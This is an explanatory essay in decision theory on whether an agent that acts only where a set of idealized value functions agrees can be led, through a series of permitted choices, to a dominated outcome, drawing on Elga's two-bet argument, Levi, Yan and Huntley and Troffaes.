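# Dynamic inconsistency when an agent acts only on verdicts shared by a set of value functions

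## What does it mean to act only on verdicts that a set of value functions shares?

Idealized values are the values a person would hold under better conditions: with more information, more time to think, fewer biases, or after long argument with people who disagree with her. Some philosophers hold that these values settle what is worth pursuing for her. Some people who work on artificial intelligence want a powerful system to serve these values instead of whatever its users ask for. Both groups have to specify which better conditions count. There are many candidates, and they may not all lead to the same values.

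Suppose a woman is deciding what to do with a large bequest. If she learned all the relevant facts and reflected alone for twenty years, she would come to care mainly about relieving illness. If she learned the same facts but spent the twenty years arguing with other people, she would come to care mainly about knowledge. Both later selves would know far more than she does, and neither would have made an obvious mistake. On the view that idealized values *constitute* what is worth pursuing, there is no independent fact about what she ought to value, so she can't ask which procedure is better at finding it. She could pick one anyway, but the choice would be arbitrary and would decide where the money goes.

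One cautious option is to act only where the later selves agree. Both think that funding a hospital is better than burning the money, so she can act on that conclusion without choosing between them. But she can't use this rule to decide whether to fund a hospital or an observatory.

Some arbitrariness remains, since someone still has to decide which procedures are serious candidates. Adding a procedure can only remove points of agreement, so a generous list leaves the agent with very little to act on. Still, it is much easier to defend the claim that five procedures are all reasonable than the claim that a particular one is right.

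An agent following this rule makes many choices over time, each acceptable by its own standard. The worry is that these choices might add up to a course of action that every value function in the set ranks below another it could have taken.

### Where the rule comes from

The closest precursor is a proposal by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, about what goal to give a superintelligent machine. The goal is roughly whatever humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together". The machine acts on those extrapolated wishes where they cohere. Where the extrapolation shows a lot of "spread", meaning that it comes out unpredictable, the machine leaves options open and waits for people to decide. If the whole picture is too chaotic, a young system leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or suspends itself,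 or goes through a controlled shutdown. The Alignment Forum's topic page on the proposal, also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, quotes him saying more bluntly that the machine "should only act on the coherent parts".

Yudkowsky's proposal has the right motive, but its rule is looser than the one at issue here, which requires complete agreement. For Yudkowsky, coherence comes in degrees. A strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one in 60%, and stopping the machine from doing something takes less agreement than steering it towards something specific. He also means coherence between people, whereas the rule here requires agreement between rival ways of idealizing, which could all be applied to one person.

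Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reach a similar structure without idealizing. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, they study a game in which a robot tries to serve a human but has to learn what she wants from her choices. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who may then switch it off. Suppose the human has two scoring rules that sometimes conflict, and the people collecting her preferences make her name a winner every time. She might settle the conflicts by weighing one rule against the other, with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. She then prefers x today and y tomorrow, which looks like error to the robot. Deferring to her is never the best choice for a robot that is certain about her values and also thinks she makes errors.

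Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the human must be free to report that two options are incomparable. Her preferences are then *incomplete*, meaning that for some pairs she neither prefers one option nor regards the two as equally good. When the robot finds its own possible actions incomparable under her preferences, it takes no action.

### Value sets, shared verdicts and gaps

A **value function** assigns a number to every outcome or course of action, with higher numbers for better ones. The **value set** is the collection of value functions the agent treats as possibly right. A **shared verdict** is a comparison, such as "X is better than Y", on which every function in the value set agrees.

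Standard expected utility theory assumes completeness, the assumption that of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. In *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory, doubted this assumption, and that Robert Aumann in 1962 found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Without completeness, a set of functions can replace the usual single one. Option x is then at least as good as option y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in the set.

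Two functions are enough for almost everything that follows. Write an outcome as a pair of scores, so that (10,0) gets 10 from the first function and 0 from the second. If the first function tracks relief of illness and the second tracks knowledge, the hospital might be (10,0) and the observatory (0,10). These two functions are the extremes. The value set also contains every weighted average of them, and an average with weight w on the second function gives an outcome (a,b) the score

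(1 − w)a + wb, with w anywhere from 0 to 1.

Setting w = 0 gives the first extreme, w = 1 gives the second, and w = 0.5 counts them equally. Adding the averages to the set doesn't change which options beat which by shared verdict, because if X scores higher than Y on both extremes, it also scores higher on every weighted average of them. The agent therefore only has to compare the options' scores on the two extremes. For example, an option that scores (7, 5) beats one that scores (6, 2) by shared verdict, because 7 > 6 and 5 > 2.

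A **gap** is a pair of options on which the functions disagree, so that there is no shared verdict. The hospital and the observatory form one. (Ties are a nuisance case. Between (7,5) and (7,2) the first function is indifferent, so there is no shared verdict that the first option is *better*, only that it is at least as good. "Better" below always means better on every function.)

The size of a disagreement doesn't affect whether the functions share a verdict. In a worked example from Benavoli and colleagues, one act scores (9.47, 3.05) and another scores (9.10, 8.88). Moving from the first act to the second loses 0.37 on one function and gains 5.83 on the other, so the functions share no verdict on which act is better. To conclude that the gain outweighs the loss, the agent would have to assume that a point on one function is worth about as much as a point on the other, and it has no shared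 verdict on that either. Multiplying every second score by 100 would leave all the shared verdicts unchanged.

### Why a gap is not a tie

A gap differs from a tie, in which the agent may as well toss a coin. Small changes to an option can be used to tell the two apart. A **sweetening** of an option is a version that every function ranks slightly higher, and a **souring** is one that every function ranks slightly lower. In the pair notation, a sweetening adds a little to both scores.

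If the agent had only one value function, the average with w = 0.5, the hospital and the observatory would tie at 5, and any sweetening would break the tie. For example, a hospital at (10.1, 0.1) would score 5.1. With the full value set, the sweetened hospital still scores lower than the observatory on the second function, 0.1 to 10, so the functions share no verdict on which is better. They would share one only if the sweetening came to more than 10 points.

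*Money-Pump Arguments*, a book on whether agents with unusual preferences end up paying for things they could have had for free, treats this insensitivity as what makes the distinction matter in practice. Take an agent with perfectly standard preferences and relabel all its ties as gaps, changing nothing else. It behaves as before and is no easier to exploit. Only when a gap survives some souring or sweetening does it make a practical difference. The book also separates gaps from unfinished homework. Someone who has never compared two holidays does not yet have a gap between them; she has one if she would still rank neither as at least as good as the other after comparing them. (The book's own conclusion is that rational agents have no gaps, so it is a hostile witness, though a very clear one.)

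The sweetening test also shows how dynamic inconsistency can arise. An agent with a tie between X and Y loses nothing by swapping one for the other. But an agent with a gap between them can accept Y in exchange for X, and a soured X in exchange for Y, even though all its value functions rank the soured X below X.

### Three ways to lack support

An option is **dominated** if every function in the value set ranks it below the same available alternative. It is **maximal** if no available option dominates it. It is **endorsed by a member** if at least one function in the value set ranks it best among the available options. In the literature on probabilities, the term for this last property is *E-admissible*.

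Being maximal is a weaker condition than being endorsed. Suppose the woman with the bequest has a third option, a school that scores (4,4). Neither the hospital nor the observatory dominates it, because the second function prefers the school to the hospital, 4 to 0, and the first prefers it to the observatory, also 4 to 0. The school is therefore maximal, but it is not endorsed, because no function ranks it best. An average with weight w gives the hospital 10(1 − w) and the observatory 10w, and at least one of those is 5 or more, while the school always gets 4.

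Troffaes (2018) gives a parallel example in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, where the uncertainty is about a coin. The agent knows only that the probability of heads is between 28% and 70%, and each probability in that range corresponds to a value function. One option pays 2.35 on either outcome. Another pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and has a higher expected payoff than the sure payment if the probability of heads is below about 41%. A third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and has a higher expected payoff than the sure payment if the probability of heads is above 35%. Those two ranges overlap, so at every probability at least one option beats the sure payment. But no single option beats it at *every* probability, so the sure payment is maximal even though it isn't best under any member of the set.

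How bad it is to choose such an option depends on what else is available. If the woman can toss a fair coin between the hospital and the observatory, and all the functions score a gamble by its average result, the toss is worth (5,5) and dominates the school. Nothing dominates the school if she can't toss the coin.

One can object to an option, or to a whole course of action, on three grounds: no member of the value set ranks it best, no weighted average of the members ranks it best, or every member ranks the same available alternative higher. If the value set already contains all the weighted averages, the first two objections are equivalent. They differ for an agent that keeps only the two extremes, as this table shows.

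| Available options | Option in question | Best on an extreme function? | Best on some average? | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10,0), (0,10), (6,6) | (6,6) | No | Yes, for w from 0.4 to 0.6 | No |
| (10,0), (0,10), (4,4) | (4,4) | No | No | No |
| (10,0), (0,10), (5,5), (4,4) | (4,4) | No | No | Yes, by (5,5) |

Being dominated is the most serious of these failings and the main concern here. In the middle row, every function ranks some alternative above (4,4), but not the same alternative for every function. Shared verdicts therefore give the agent no guidance to move to either the hospital or the observatory. One can find this unsatisfying without being able to say which switch the agent should have made. In the bottom row, however, every function ranks (5,5) above (4,4), so an agent that ends up with (4,4) has gone against a shared verdict, the only kind of guidance it claims to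 follow.

In a single choice, a dominated option is easy to spot and the rule forbids it. Over a series of choices, the agent can still end up with a dominated result, because the alternative that dominates it may no longer be available when the agent makes the choice that completes it.

### Choosing in sequence

A **decision tree** represents such a series of choices. It has a point for each choice the agent may face and for each chance event, with branches leading from each point to later points or to final outcomes. A **plan** specifies what the agent will do at every choice it may face. Each plan leads to an outcome or a gamble over outcomes, so it gets a pair of scores and can be maximal or dominated, like any other option.

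What an agent does in a decision tree depends on which of four styles it uses to relate its present choice to later ones. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a standard case that helps distinguish them. An agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A and knows in advance that a trader will offer to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for a worse version of A.

A *myopic* agent treats each choice as if it were the only one. It likes each of the three swaps, so it takes them all and ends with soured A when it could have kept A.

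A *naive* agent picks an acceptable plan from all those available and starts on it without asking whether it will follow through. It might plan to end up with B, get B, and then take the last swap because it prefers soured A to B.

An agent that uses **backward induction** predicts its last choice first and reasons back to the present one. It foresees that it would later swap B for soured A, so it keeps C instead of swapping it for B, and pays nothing.

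A *resolute* agent adopts a plan and carries it out even when a choice, considered on its own, would not require it. If it planned to get B, it keeps B and refuses the last swap, although it prefers what the trader is offering.

Backward induction relies on **separability**, the principle that what is rational at a choice depends only on what can still be reached from it. Resolute choice rejects this principle. An agent that accepts it cannot justify turning down soured A by the fact that it once had A, because A is no longer available.

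This trader cannot exploit an agent that acts only on shared verdicts. If every function ranks X above Y and Y above Z, then every function ranks X above Z, so shared verdicts cannot form a cycle. The agent is vulnerable in the gaps, where the functions share no verdict and it needs a further policy. Under **free picking**, it may take any maximal option. Under **default-keeping**, it leaves its current position only when a shared verdict favours the change. The best-known attack on agents with gaps, a two-bet argument by the philosopher Adam Elga, concerns uncertain probabilities. No published work appears to have applied it to idealized values, so doing so extends the literature and has to be justified by its own arithmetic.

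## How can choices that are each allowed end worse by every value function?

The two-bet argument concerns people whose evidence is too thin to support a precise probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives the example of a stranger on the street who pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Many philosophers would say that an onlooker can't reasonably assign a single probability to the next item being toothpaste, and that a range such as 10% to 80% is better. On this view, even unlimited computing power wouldn't give her a precise figure, because her evidence would be just as thin.

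Elga disagrees. He thinks a perfectly rational agent always has a precise probability, because nobody has a good account of how an agent with a range of probabilities should act. Each probability in the range gives its own ranking of the agent's options, so she is in much the same position as the woman with the bequest, whose value functions rank the hospital and the observatory differently.

### The two bets

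Let H be some proposition, for instance that it will rain tomorrow. A bookmaker offers the agent two bets on it:

- Bet A: she loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

He offers Bet A, waits for her answer, and then immediately offers Bet B. She knows from the start that both offers are coming. Between the offers, she learns nothing about the weather and doesn't change her mind about it. She cares only about money, and a gain of $10 is twice as good for her as a gain of $5.

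If she takes both bets, she wins one and loses the other whatever the weather, and gains $5 overall. If she refuses both, she gains nothing.

Elga's main premise is only that a perfectly rational agent in this situation takes at least one of the bets. He does not claim that she has to take both, since someone who is 90% sure of rain expects $12.50 from Bet B alone, which is better than the certain $5 from both.

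Anyone with a precise probability will do so. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the arithmetic. If the agent's probability for H is x, the expected values of the bets are

Bet A: −10x + 15(1 − x) = 15 − 25x

Bet B: 15x − 10(1 − x) = 25x − 10

Bet A is worth taking if the probability x is below 3/5, and Bet B is worth taking if x is above 2/5. Every value of x meets at least one of these conditions, so there is no probability at which she would want to refuse both bets.

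### Why permissive rules allow both refusals

An agent with a range of probabilities needs a rule for choosing. Roberts lists the obvious candidates in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, a reply to Elga. Under a *demanding* rule, she may choose an option only if it is best at every probability in her set. This rule allows her neither to take Bet A nor to refuse it, since taking it isn't best at 80% and refusing it isn't best at 10%. Under a *strict* rule, she somehow picks one probability from the set and bets as if it were hers, which Elga thinks makes the range pointless. Under a *permissive* rule, she may choose any option that is best at one or more probabilities in the set.

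Permissive rules naturally suit someone who thinks her evidence leaves several answers open, but they go wrong with the two bets. Bet A is worth $12.50 if the probability of rain is 10% and −$5 if it is 80%. Bet B is worth −$7.50 at 10% and $10 at 80%. She may therefore take or refuse either bet. She can turn down Bet A on the grounds that rain is likely, then turn down Bet B on the grounds that rain is unlikely. No single probability supports both refusals, but the rule applies to each choice separately, so she doesn't have to rely on the same probability twice.

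Elga counts the rules of Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and I. J. Good, among others, as permissive in this sense. (His original list also included a worst-case rule, which he withdrew in his *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*.)

Requiring each choice to be ranked best by at least one value function in the set wouldn't prevent the double refusal. This test is stricter than maximality only when there are three or more options, as in the earlier example, where the school was maximal although no value function ranked it best. If the agent can only take a bet or leave it, any maximal option is also best on some value function in the set, ties aside.

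Mahtani works through what happens if the agent thinks ahead, and foresight doesn't help much either. If the agent has already taken Bet A, taking Bet B as well would give her a certain $5, while refusing it would leave her with Bet A alone, which is worth more than $5 at a probability of 10% and less at 80%. Her rule therefore allows either choice. It also allows either if she has refused Bet A. So when she considers Bet A, she can't work out from her rule what she will do about Bet B.

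If the agent could predict that she would answer the second bet the same way as the first, her first choice would be between $5 and nothing, and she would take Bet A. A permissive rule gives her no basis for that prediction. Mahtani thinks this is realistic. She argues that people who lack a precise probability settle bets on a whim, and may accept a bet five minutes after refusing it. If the agent's whims are effectively independent tosses of a fair coin, she will refuse both bets one time in four.

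The wider her range of probabilities for H, the more she can pass up. Bet A amounts to a $10 ticket that pays $25 if H is false, and Bet B to a $10 ticket that pays $25 if H is true. At a probability of 80%, the first ticket is worth only $5, so a permissive rule lets her refuse it at any higher price. At 10%, the second is worth only $2.50, so she may refuse it at any price above that. She could therefore turn down a pair of tickets that costs a little over $7.50 and is certain to return $25. With a range of 49% to 51%, she could pass up just under 50 cents at most. Elga is right that some such pair of bets exists for any imprecise probability, but for a narrow range the loss is small compared with the stakes.

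### Does anyone accept this result?

A defender of imprecise probabilities can accept all the arithmetic so far and still deny the main premise, that refusing both bets is irrational. Elga finds it implausible that a perfectly rational agent could refuse both, but admits to having "no additional arguments". He asks the reader to picture someone who cares only about money, knows in advance that both bets will be offered, and still turns both down. Mahtani agrees and thinks no argument is necessary, because refusing both would "just be a stupid thing to do". Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, is more guarded and calls Elga's principle "putative".

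Elga names one philosopher, Isaac Levi, who openly accepted this consequence. According to Elga, Levi thought it was unavoidable if rational people may have indeterminate probabilities, which he found overwhelmingly plausible. He also thought that forbidding it would make people's judgments of probability too rigid over time.

Levi's own texts are less clear-cut. The passage Elga quotes, from Levi's *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985), is about a different puzzle, due to Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. In one choice, the agent can bet on red or on black. In another, she can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow". A winning bet always pays $100. Levi says that she may choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second, although someone with a single probability who prefers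 red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". But he calls the two choices "two distinct hypothetical contexts". If someone offers her both jointly, he says, she faces one problem with four options, and the analysis is quite different.

Fourteen years later, in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) discussed a case very close to Elga's. One bet wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, and another bet does the reverse. Walley had worried that a cautious agent could refuse each bet and end up with nothing. Levi saw no problem. He argued that an agent who expects both offers "should consider them together" and take both, for a guaranteed gain of $10, while an agent who doesn't expect the second offer has nothing to worry about when she answers the first.

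Elga's agent expects both offers, so Levi would apparently give her the same advice as Elga does. Levi therefore offers less support for refusing both bets than Elga suggests. But his advice doesn't settle what the agent may do if she has already refused Bet A and faces only Bet B. The rule that Elga takes from Levi's earlier work lets her refuse Bet B too.

### The same trap with values

The same reasoning applies to idealized values with a few changes in wording. Suppose the woman's bequest includes a laboratory in a town that badly needs doctors and a clinic in another town that has few patients and a good university. Act A turns the laboratory into a clinic. It scores 15 on relief of illness and −10 on knowledge, or (15, −10). Act B turns the clinic into a laboratory and scores (−10, 15). Doing both makes the two institutions swap towns and scores (5, 5). Doing neither scores (0, 0).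 She knows now that she has to decide about Act A this month and about Act B next month.

Let w again be the weight on knowledge, and suppose her value set contains every average with w from 0.1 to 0.8. This means that all her candidates care at least a little about both things. The acts are then worth

Act A: 15(1 − w) − 10w = 15 − 25w

Act B: −10(1 − w) + 15w = 25w − 10

These are the formulas for the two bets, with the weight on knowledge, w, in place of the probability of rain. Refusing Act A is right only if w is at least 0.6, and refusing Act B is right only if w is at most 0.4. No weight meets both conditions, so no member of the value set supports refusing both.

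| Plan | Score at w = 0.1 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A only | 12.5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Act B only | −7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that acts only on shared verdicts may have none to act on at either of two steps. This month her value functions disagree about whether Act A is better than leaving the laboratory alone, so under free picking she may leave it alone. Next month they disagree about Act B, so she may leave the clinic alone. If she leaves both alone, both institutions stay in the wrong towns. Every function in the set ranks this outcome below the swap, which she could have brought about by choosing Act A and then Act B, since both were also permitted.

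The swap can beat doing nothing on every value function in the set without being best on any of them. In the full value set, it is best for the functions with w between 0.4 and 0.6. But suppose she has only two candidates, one with w = 0.1 and the other with w = 0.8, and doesn't include the averages between them. Act A alone scores highest on the first, at 12.5, and Act B alone scores highest on the second, at 10. The swap comes second on both, ahead of doing nothing.

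If this agent required at least one value function in the set to rank her whole plan first, she would have to do Act A alone or Act B alone, never both. This doesn't weaken the case against doing neither, because every value function still ranks doing both above doing neither, even though none ranks doing both first.

Roberts points out that if someone refuses both bets, then on every probability in her set at least one of the refusals is a mistake, although which one varies. The same is true of the buildings. But once she has refused Act A, this agreement doesn't give her a shared verdict on Act B. On functions with w above 0.4, she should now do Act B. On functions with w below 0.4, refusing Act A was a mistake and doing Act B would be a second one. At w = 0.1, it would take her from 0 down to −7.5.

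Accepting both acts can also be the dominated plan. In a second version of the example in Levi's 1999 paper, each bet wins $45 or loses $55. Read as values, the two acts score (45, −55) and (−55, 45), so doing both scores (−10, −10), which is worse than doing neither on every function. In the earlier pair, which scores (55, −45) and (−45, 55), doing both gains 10 on every function. Yet in both versions, the functions disagree about whether each act on its own is better than doing nothing. An agent who checks only for a shared verdict on the current act therefore can't tell which case she is in. Levi uses the two versions to make a related complaint, that rules based only on pairwise comparisons discard relevant information.

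### What changes when values replace probabilities

Levi's theory allows both sets of probabilities and sets of values, which gives some precedent for treating them alike. He says that his treatment of the Ellsberg puzzle has an exact parallel for indeterminate values. But the two cases also differ, in some ways that could matter.

One difference is that the bets have a common unit of value. They pay in dollars whether or not it rains, and a dollar is worth the same to the agent either way. Relieved illness and knowledge have no such common unit. Domination doesn't require one, since stretching the knowledge scale doesn't change any shared verdict. Levi's 1985 framework goes further and allows the agent to rescale each value function freely.

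The numerical value of each weight does depend on the scale. If the woman multiplies every knowledge score by 100, the function that had w = 0.5 now has a weight of about 0.01 on knowledge, although it ranks all the options exactly as before. So the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 only describe where certain functions fall on one choice of scale. On any scale, no function in the set supports both refusals.

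The sums above also assume that values add across acts, so that the score for doing both is the score for Act A plus the score for Act B. Elga makes a similar assumption about money, and says he does so purely for convenience. It is a bigger assumption with buildings. The researchers who lose their laboratory under Act A might move into the new one under Act B, which would make doing both better than the sum of the two scores. Or two moves in two months might exhaust everyone and make doing both worse than the sum.

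The remedy is to score the four plans directly. The swap still dominates doing neither if disruption lowers its score from (5, 5) to (2, 2), but not if disruption lowers it to (−1, −1). In the second case, doing neither is maximal, although every function still ranks one of the single acts above it. The argument therefore doesn't require full additivity. It requires only that doing both beats doing neither on every function, and that the functions disagree about each act when it comes up. Whether two real projects combine this way is a factual matter.

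The last difference is that the agent will find out tomorrow whether it rains, and so which bet would have paid, but she will never find out the correct value of w. If it rains, she can at least say that refusing Bet A saved her $10. If idealized values constitute what is worth pursuing, and rival idealizations are equally good, then w has no correct value.

If anything, this makes domination more important in the value case. No later event can show that the woman was right to refuse Act A or wrong to refuse Act B, so a critic who faults either choice alone has to take sides between her value functions. A critic can avoid taking sides by pointing out that she could have had the swap.

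However, the charge depends on which value functions she included. Taking both bets leaves the agent $5 richer whatever the weather, and she can see this without having any opinion about rain. The swap, by contrast, is better than doing nothing on every function she included. The exact limits on w don't matter, because the swap would also be better for someone who cared only about illness or only about knowledge. But suppose another procedure for idealizing her values had produced a strong attachment to leaving old buildings alone, and she took that procedure seriously. Then there would be no shared verdict in favour of the swap, and no grounds for criticizing her.

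### Irrational, or only worse?

Elga assumes that anyone who knowingly ends up with a dominated result is irrational. Leo Yan disagrees in *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, arguing that when options resist comparison, an agent who makes a series of choices she knows will end badly can be just as rational as someone who avoids doing so.

His examples involve swaps. Suppose a woman can't rank coffee against tea, and a slight improvement to either wouldn't settle it. On Monday a café offers her good coffee or ordinary tea. She takes the tea, and the waiter offers to swap it for ordinary coffee. If she accepts, she ends up with ordinary coffee when she could have had good coffee, so it seems she ought to keep the tea. On Tuesday the café offers her good tea or ordinary coffee. She takes the coffee, and the waiter offers to swap it for ordinary tea. By the same reasoning, she ought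 to keep the coffee.

But her last choice is the same on both days: ordinary coffee or ordinary tea. If the rationality of a choice depends only on the value of what is available at the time, it can't favour tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday. Yan concludes that the following claims can't all be true:

- It is less rational to make a series of choices that one knows will end worse than an available alternative than to make a series that won't.
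- One series of choices is less rational than another only if some of the individual choices in it are less rational.
- When only value matters, one option is more rational to choose than another only if a comparison of the options now available favours it.

He rejects the first claim, and spends much of the paper on the drawbacks of rejecting either of the others. Suppose a series of choices can be irrational even though each choice in it is fine. The woman holding the tea wants to know what to do now. Either the verdict on the series has no bearing on that, in which case it gives her no guidance, or it does, in which case options she no longer has affect what it is rational for her to choose.

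Yan thinks that this second possibility amounts to the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of letting money already spent decide what to do next. He borrows the example of a half-dug canal. If the canal wouldn't be worth completing had nature dug the first half, the fact that somebody paid for the digging doesn't make it worth completing. Yan allows that an agent with a gap may use her past choices as a tie-breaker, just as she may toss a coin, but he thinks nothing obliges her to.

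Yan also gives a positive argument, which starts with two people instead of one. Two parents are choosing something for their child and have exactly the same preferences on her behalf, including the same gaps. One parent chooses between two options that neither can rank. The other decides whether to keep that choice or switch to a slightly worse version of the option the first parent turned down. Whatever one parent does, the other has no reason to prefer either answer. So neither has chosen badly, even if the child ends up with something they both rank below what she could have had. Yan compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each choose rationally can both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He then replaces the two parents with one person at two times and says that the verdict should stay the same.

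The same reasoning applies to the woman with the buildings. Suppose one trustee is in charge of the laboratory and another is in charge of the clinic, and both have the same value set. If each expects the other to do nothing, neither has a shared verdict in favour of acting. Both can then do nothing without either making an identifiable mistake.

The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is weaker than it looks. The prisoners want different things, so each is still tempted to defect after they have talked. The parents want exactly the same thing, and a minute's conversation would be enough to avoid the bad result. Parents who had no chance to talk are easier to excuse than parents who knew the whole set-up, agreed about everything and still came home with the worse option. A single person with a good memory looks more like the parents who knew.

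Yan says that most of us would advise someone facing such a series to pick either option and stick with it, but he stipulates that his agent can't simply resolve to do this. His conclusion may therefore be right for an agent who can't bind herself, yet leave open what to say about one who can.

Elga and Yan both accept something like separability, though they reach different conclusions. Elga holds that Bet B presents the agent with the same choice whether or not she has refused Bet A, and he uses this to reject proposals on which an earlier refusal or a plan would oblige her to take Bet B. He adds that refusing both bets is irrational, and concludes that rational agents have precise probabilities. Yan starts from the assumption that some options resist comparison, and concludes that the bad series need not be irrational. Neither gives an argument that should persuade someone who starts from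 the other's assumption.

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that borrows Elga's title, uses his conclusion against the worry that there is no impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action over another. Anyone who applied the same conclusion to values would have to settle on a single value function, which is the arbitrary choice that the woman with the bequest wanted to avoid.

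She may not need to resolve the dispute if she is acting for other people. Suppose the buildings belong to a trust, and her job is to serve the idealized values of the people who live in the two towns. Whether she was irrational might matter to someone deciding whether to blame her, but the residents have a different complaint. The swap was better than what they got on every account of their values that she took seriously, and she knew that both decisions were coming. Telling them that each of her choices was permissible doesn't answer that complaint. She also can't say that she was avoiding taking sides between rival accounts of their values, because those accounts agreed that the swap was better.

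She would be in a much better position if she had done Act A alone. Residents who care mostly about knowledge would be unhappy, but she could defend the result by pointing to a candidate that ranks it highest. She has no such defence for doing nothing. Yan's own example makes the same point, since showing that the parents did nothing wrong doesn't help the child.

Someone spending her own money on her own projects can perhaps accept Yan's verdict and the loss, but a trustee imposes the loss on the people she serves. Even if she has been perfectly rational throughout, they have good reason to want her to follow a rule other than free picking.

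## When do choices that are sound one by one add up to a sound plan?

Free picking tests each choice separately, while the residents' complaint is about both choices together. Knowing when these two standards can give different results helps in finding a rule that serves the residents better. If a plan is maximal as a whole, every part of it passes the test. But parts that all pass can still add up to a dominated plan, and for an agent with enough foresight this happens only where the value functions disagree.

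### From the plan to its parts

If a plan is maximal, then at any choice the agent might reach while following it, the rest of the plan is also maximal among the options she still has.

If a plan is undominated at the outset, meaning that no other plan scores higher on every value function, then its continuation is also undominated at any later choice the agent has some chance of reaching. Suppose instead that another continuation scored higher at one of those choices, by 2 points on the first function and 1 point on the second. The agent could then have adopted a plan that differs from the original only in switching to that continuation. The new plan's expected gain would be (2, 1) if she were certain to reach the choice, or (0.6, 0.3) if she had a 30% chance of reaching it. Either way, every function would rank the new plan above the original, so the original would have been dominated at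 the outset.

The proof applies only to choices that the plan has some chance of reaching, and only if each function scores a gamble by its expected value. A plan to do both Act A and Act B can be maximal even if it contains an absurd instruction for what to do after refusing Act A, because an agent who follows the plan never refuses Act A.

### Why the converse fails

The woman's refusal of both acts shows that choices can each be sound without adding up to a sound plan. Her value functions all favor changing both answers, but they disagree about changing either one alone, and she never faces the two changes as a single choice.

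An agent with a single value function doesn't have this problem. If her plan isn't the best available, she can improve at least one choice in the tree while keeping her later choices fixed. Suppose an agent with w = 0.5 plans to refuse both acts. She can find her mistake by considering what she would do after Act A, when refusing Act B is worth 2.5 and doing it is worth 5. Once she corrects this, doing both acts comes out best. With the whole value set, refusing Act B after Act A isn't a mistake, because refusing is worth 12.5 at w = 0.1.

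Predicting her own behaviour accurately doesn't help her either. If she knows she will refuse Act B whatever happens, her first choice is between (15, −10) and (0, 0), which is a gap because the value functions disagree about which is better.

An agent's plan can be dominated even if she makes only one choice. Suppose that the trust can afford only one conversion, and that a fair coin decides which act the woman may accept or refuse. Refusing is maximal whichever act comes up. But always refusing scores (0, 0), while always accepting scores (2.5, 2.5), the average of (15, −10) and (−10, 15), so a plan of always refusing is dominated. The residents can criticize only her policy, which is a weaker charge than they had when she made two choices. Once the coin has landed, refusing is better according to some function, and she could not have reached an outcome that is better according to every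 function.

### Shared verdicts are safe with foresight

Suppose that at every choice in the tree, one option is best by every value function, given what the agent will do later.

She can reason backwards from the end. At each of her last possible choices, every function ranks the same option highest, so she knows she will take it and can replace the choice with its result. The choices just before these then become the last ones, and she can treat them the same way. When she gets back to the start, she has the plan that backward induction would produce for each function separately. Backward induction finds a best plan for a single function, so every function in the set ranks this plan first.

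The words "given what she will do later" are essential. Suppose the woman could plant a garden on an empty plot, for a score of (1, 1), or leave the plot empty for a year and then build a library on it, for a score of (6, 6). If she compares the garden only with the empty plot, she will plant the garden because it scores higher on every function, even though the library would score higher still on all of them. But someone with only one of these value functions would make the same mistake if she looked no further than this year.

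Acts that interact can cause the same problem. Suppose two new wards would each score (3, 3) alone, but would compete for the same few nurses and score (−1, −1) together. An agent that scores the second ward as if the first didn't exist will build both. Again, an agent with only one value function could make the same mistake.

Interaction can also work the other way. Suppose half a bridge scores (−4, −4) and a whole bridge scores (6, 6). Every function ranks half a bridge below building nothing, but once the first half is up, every function ranks building the second half above stopping. The agent can therefore expect to finish if she starts, so the shared verdict is to start. She can't rely on her later choice in the same way with the two buildings, because after Act A the functions differ on whether Act B is worth doing.

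A single gap does no harm if shared verdicts settle every other choice and the agent correctly predicts what she will pick in the gap. Suppose the gap comes last, she would pick P there, and she can stop earlier with S, which every function ranks above P. She then stops with S. No option Q that she might have picked instead of P can dominate S. If one did, every function would rank Q above S and S above P, so Q would dominate P and she wouldn't have been free to pick P.

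If the gap comes first, each option in it leads to a later result that every function ranks best among those still within reach. Any plan that dominated the agent's pick would therefore be no better, on any function, than one of the results she compared the pick with directly, so she would have rejected the pick. This also holds with chance events, since they only average the results. An agent with good foresight can therefore end up with a dominated plan only if the tree has at least two gaps.

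### When the solution of a part depends on the whole

*Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) studies these questions for a very wide class of rules. It assumes only that the agent can sort any finite menu of gambles into acceptable and unacceptable ones, with at least one acceptable. The outcomes don't have to be numbers, and the agent doesn't need a single ranking of them. An agent with a value set fits this description, although the paper is not about idealized values.

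Their central idea is *subtree perfectness*, which they adapt from Reinhard Selten's work on games. Suppose someone can take scones or move on to a second choice between cake and ice cream. She can work out which plans are acceptable for the whole problem and see what they prescribe at the second choice, or she can solve the second choice as if it were the whole problem. A rule is subtree perfect if these two methods always agree at every point that some acceptable plan reaches.

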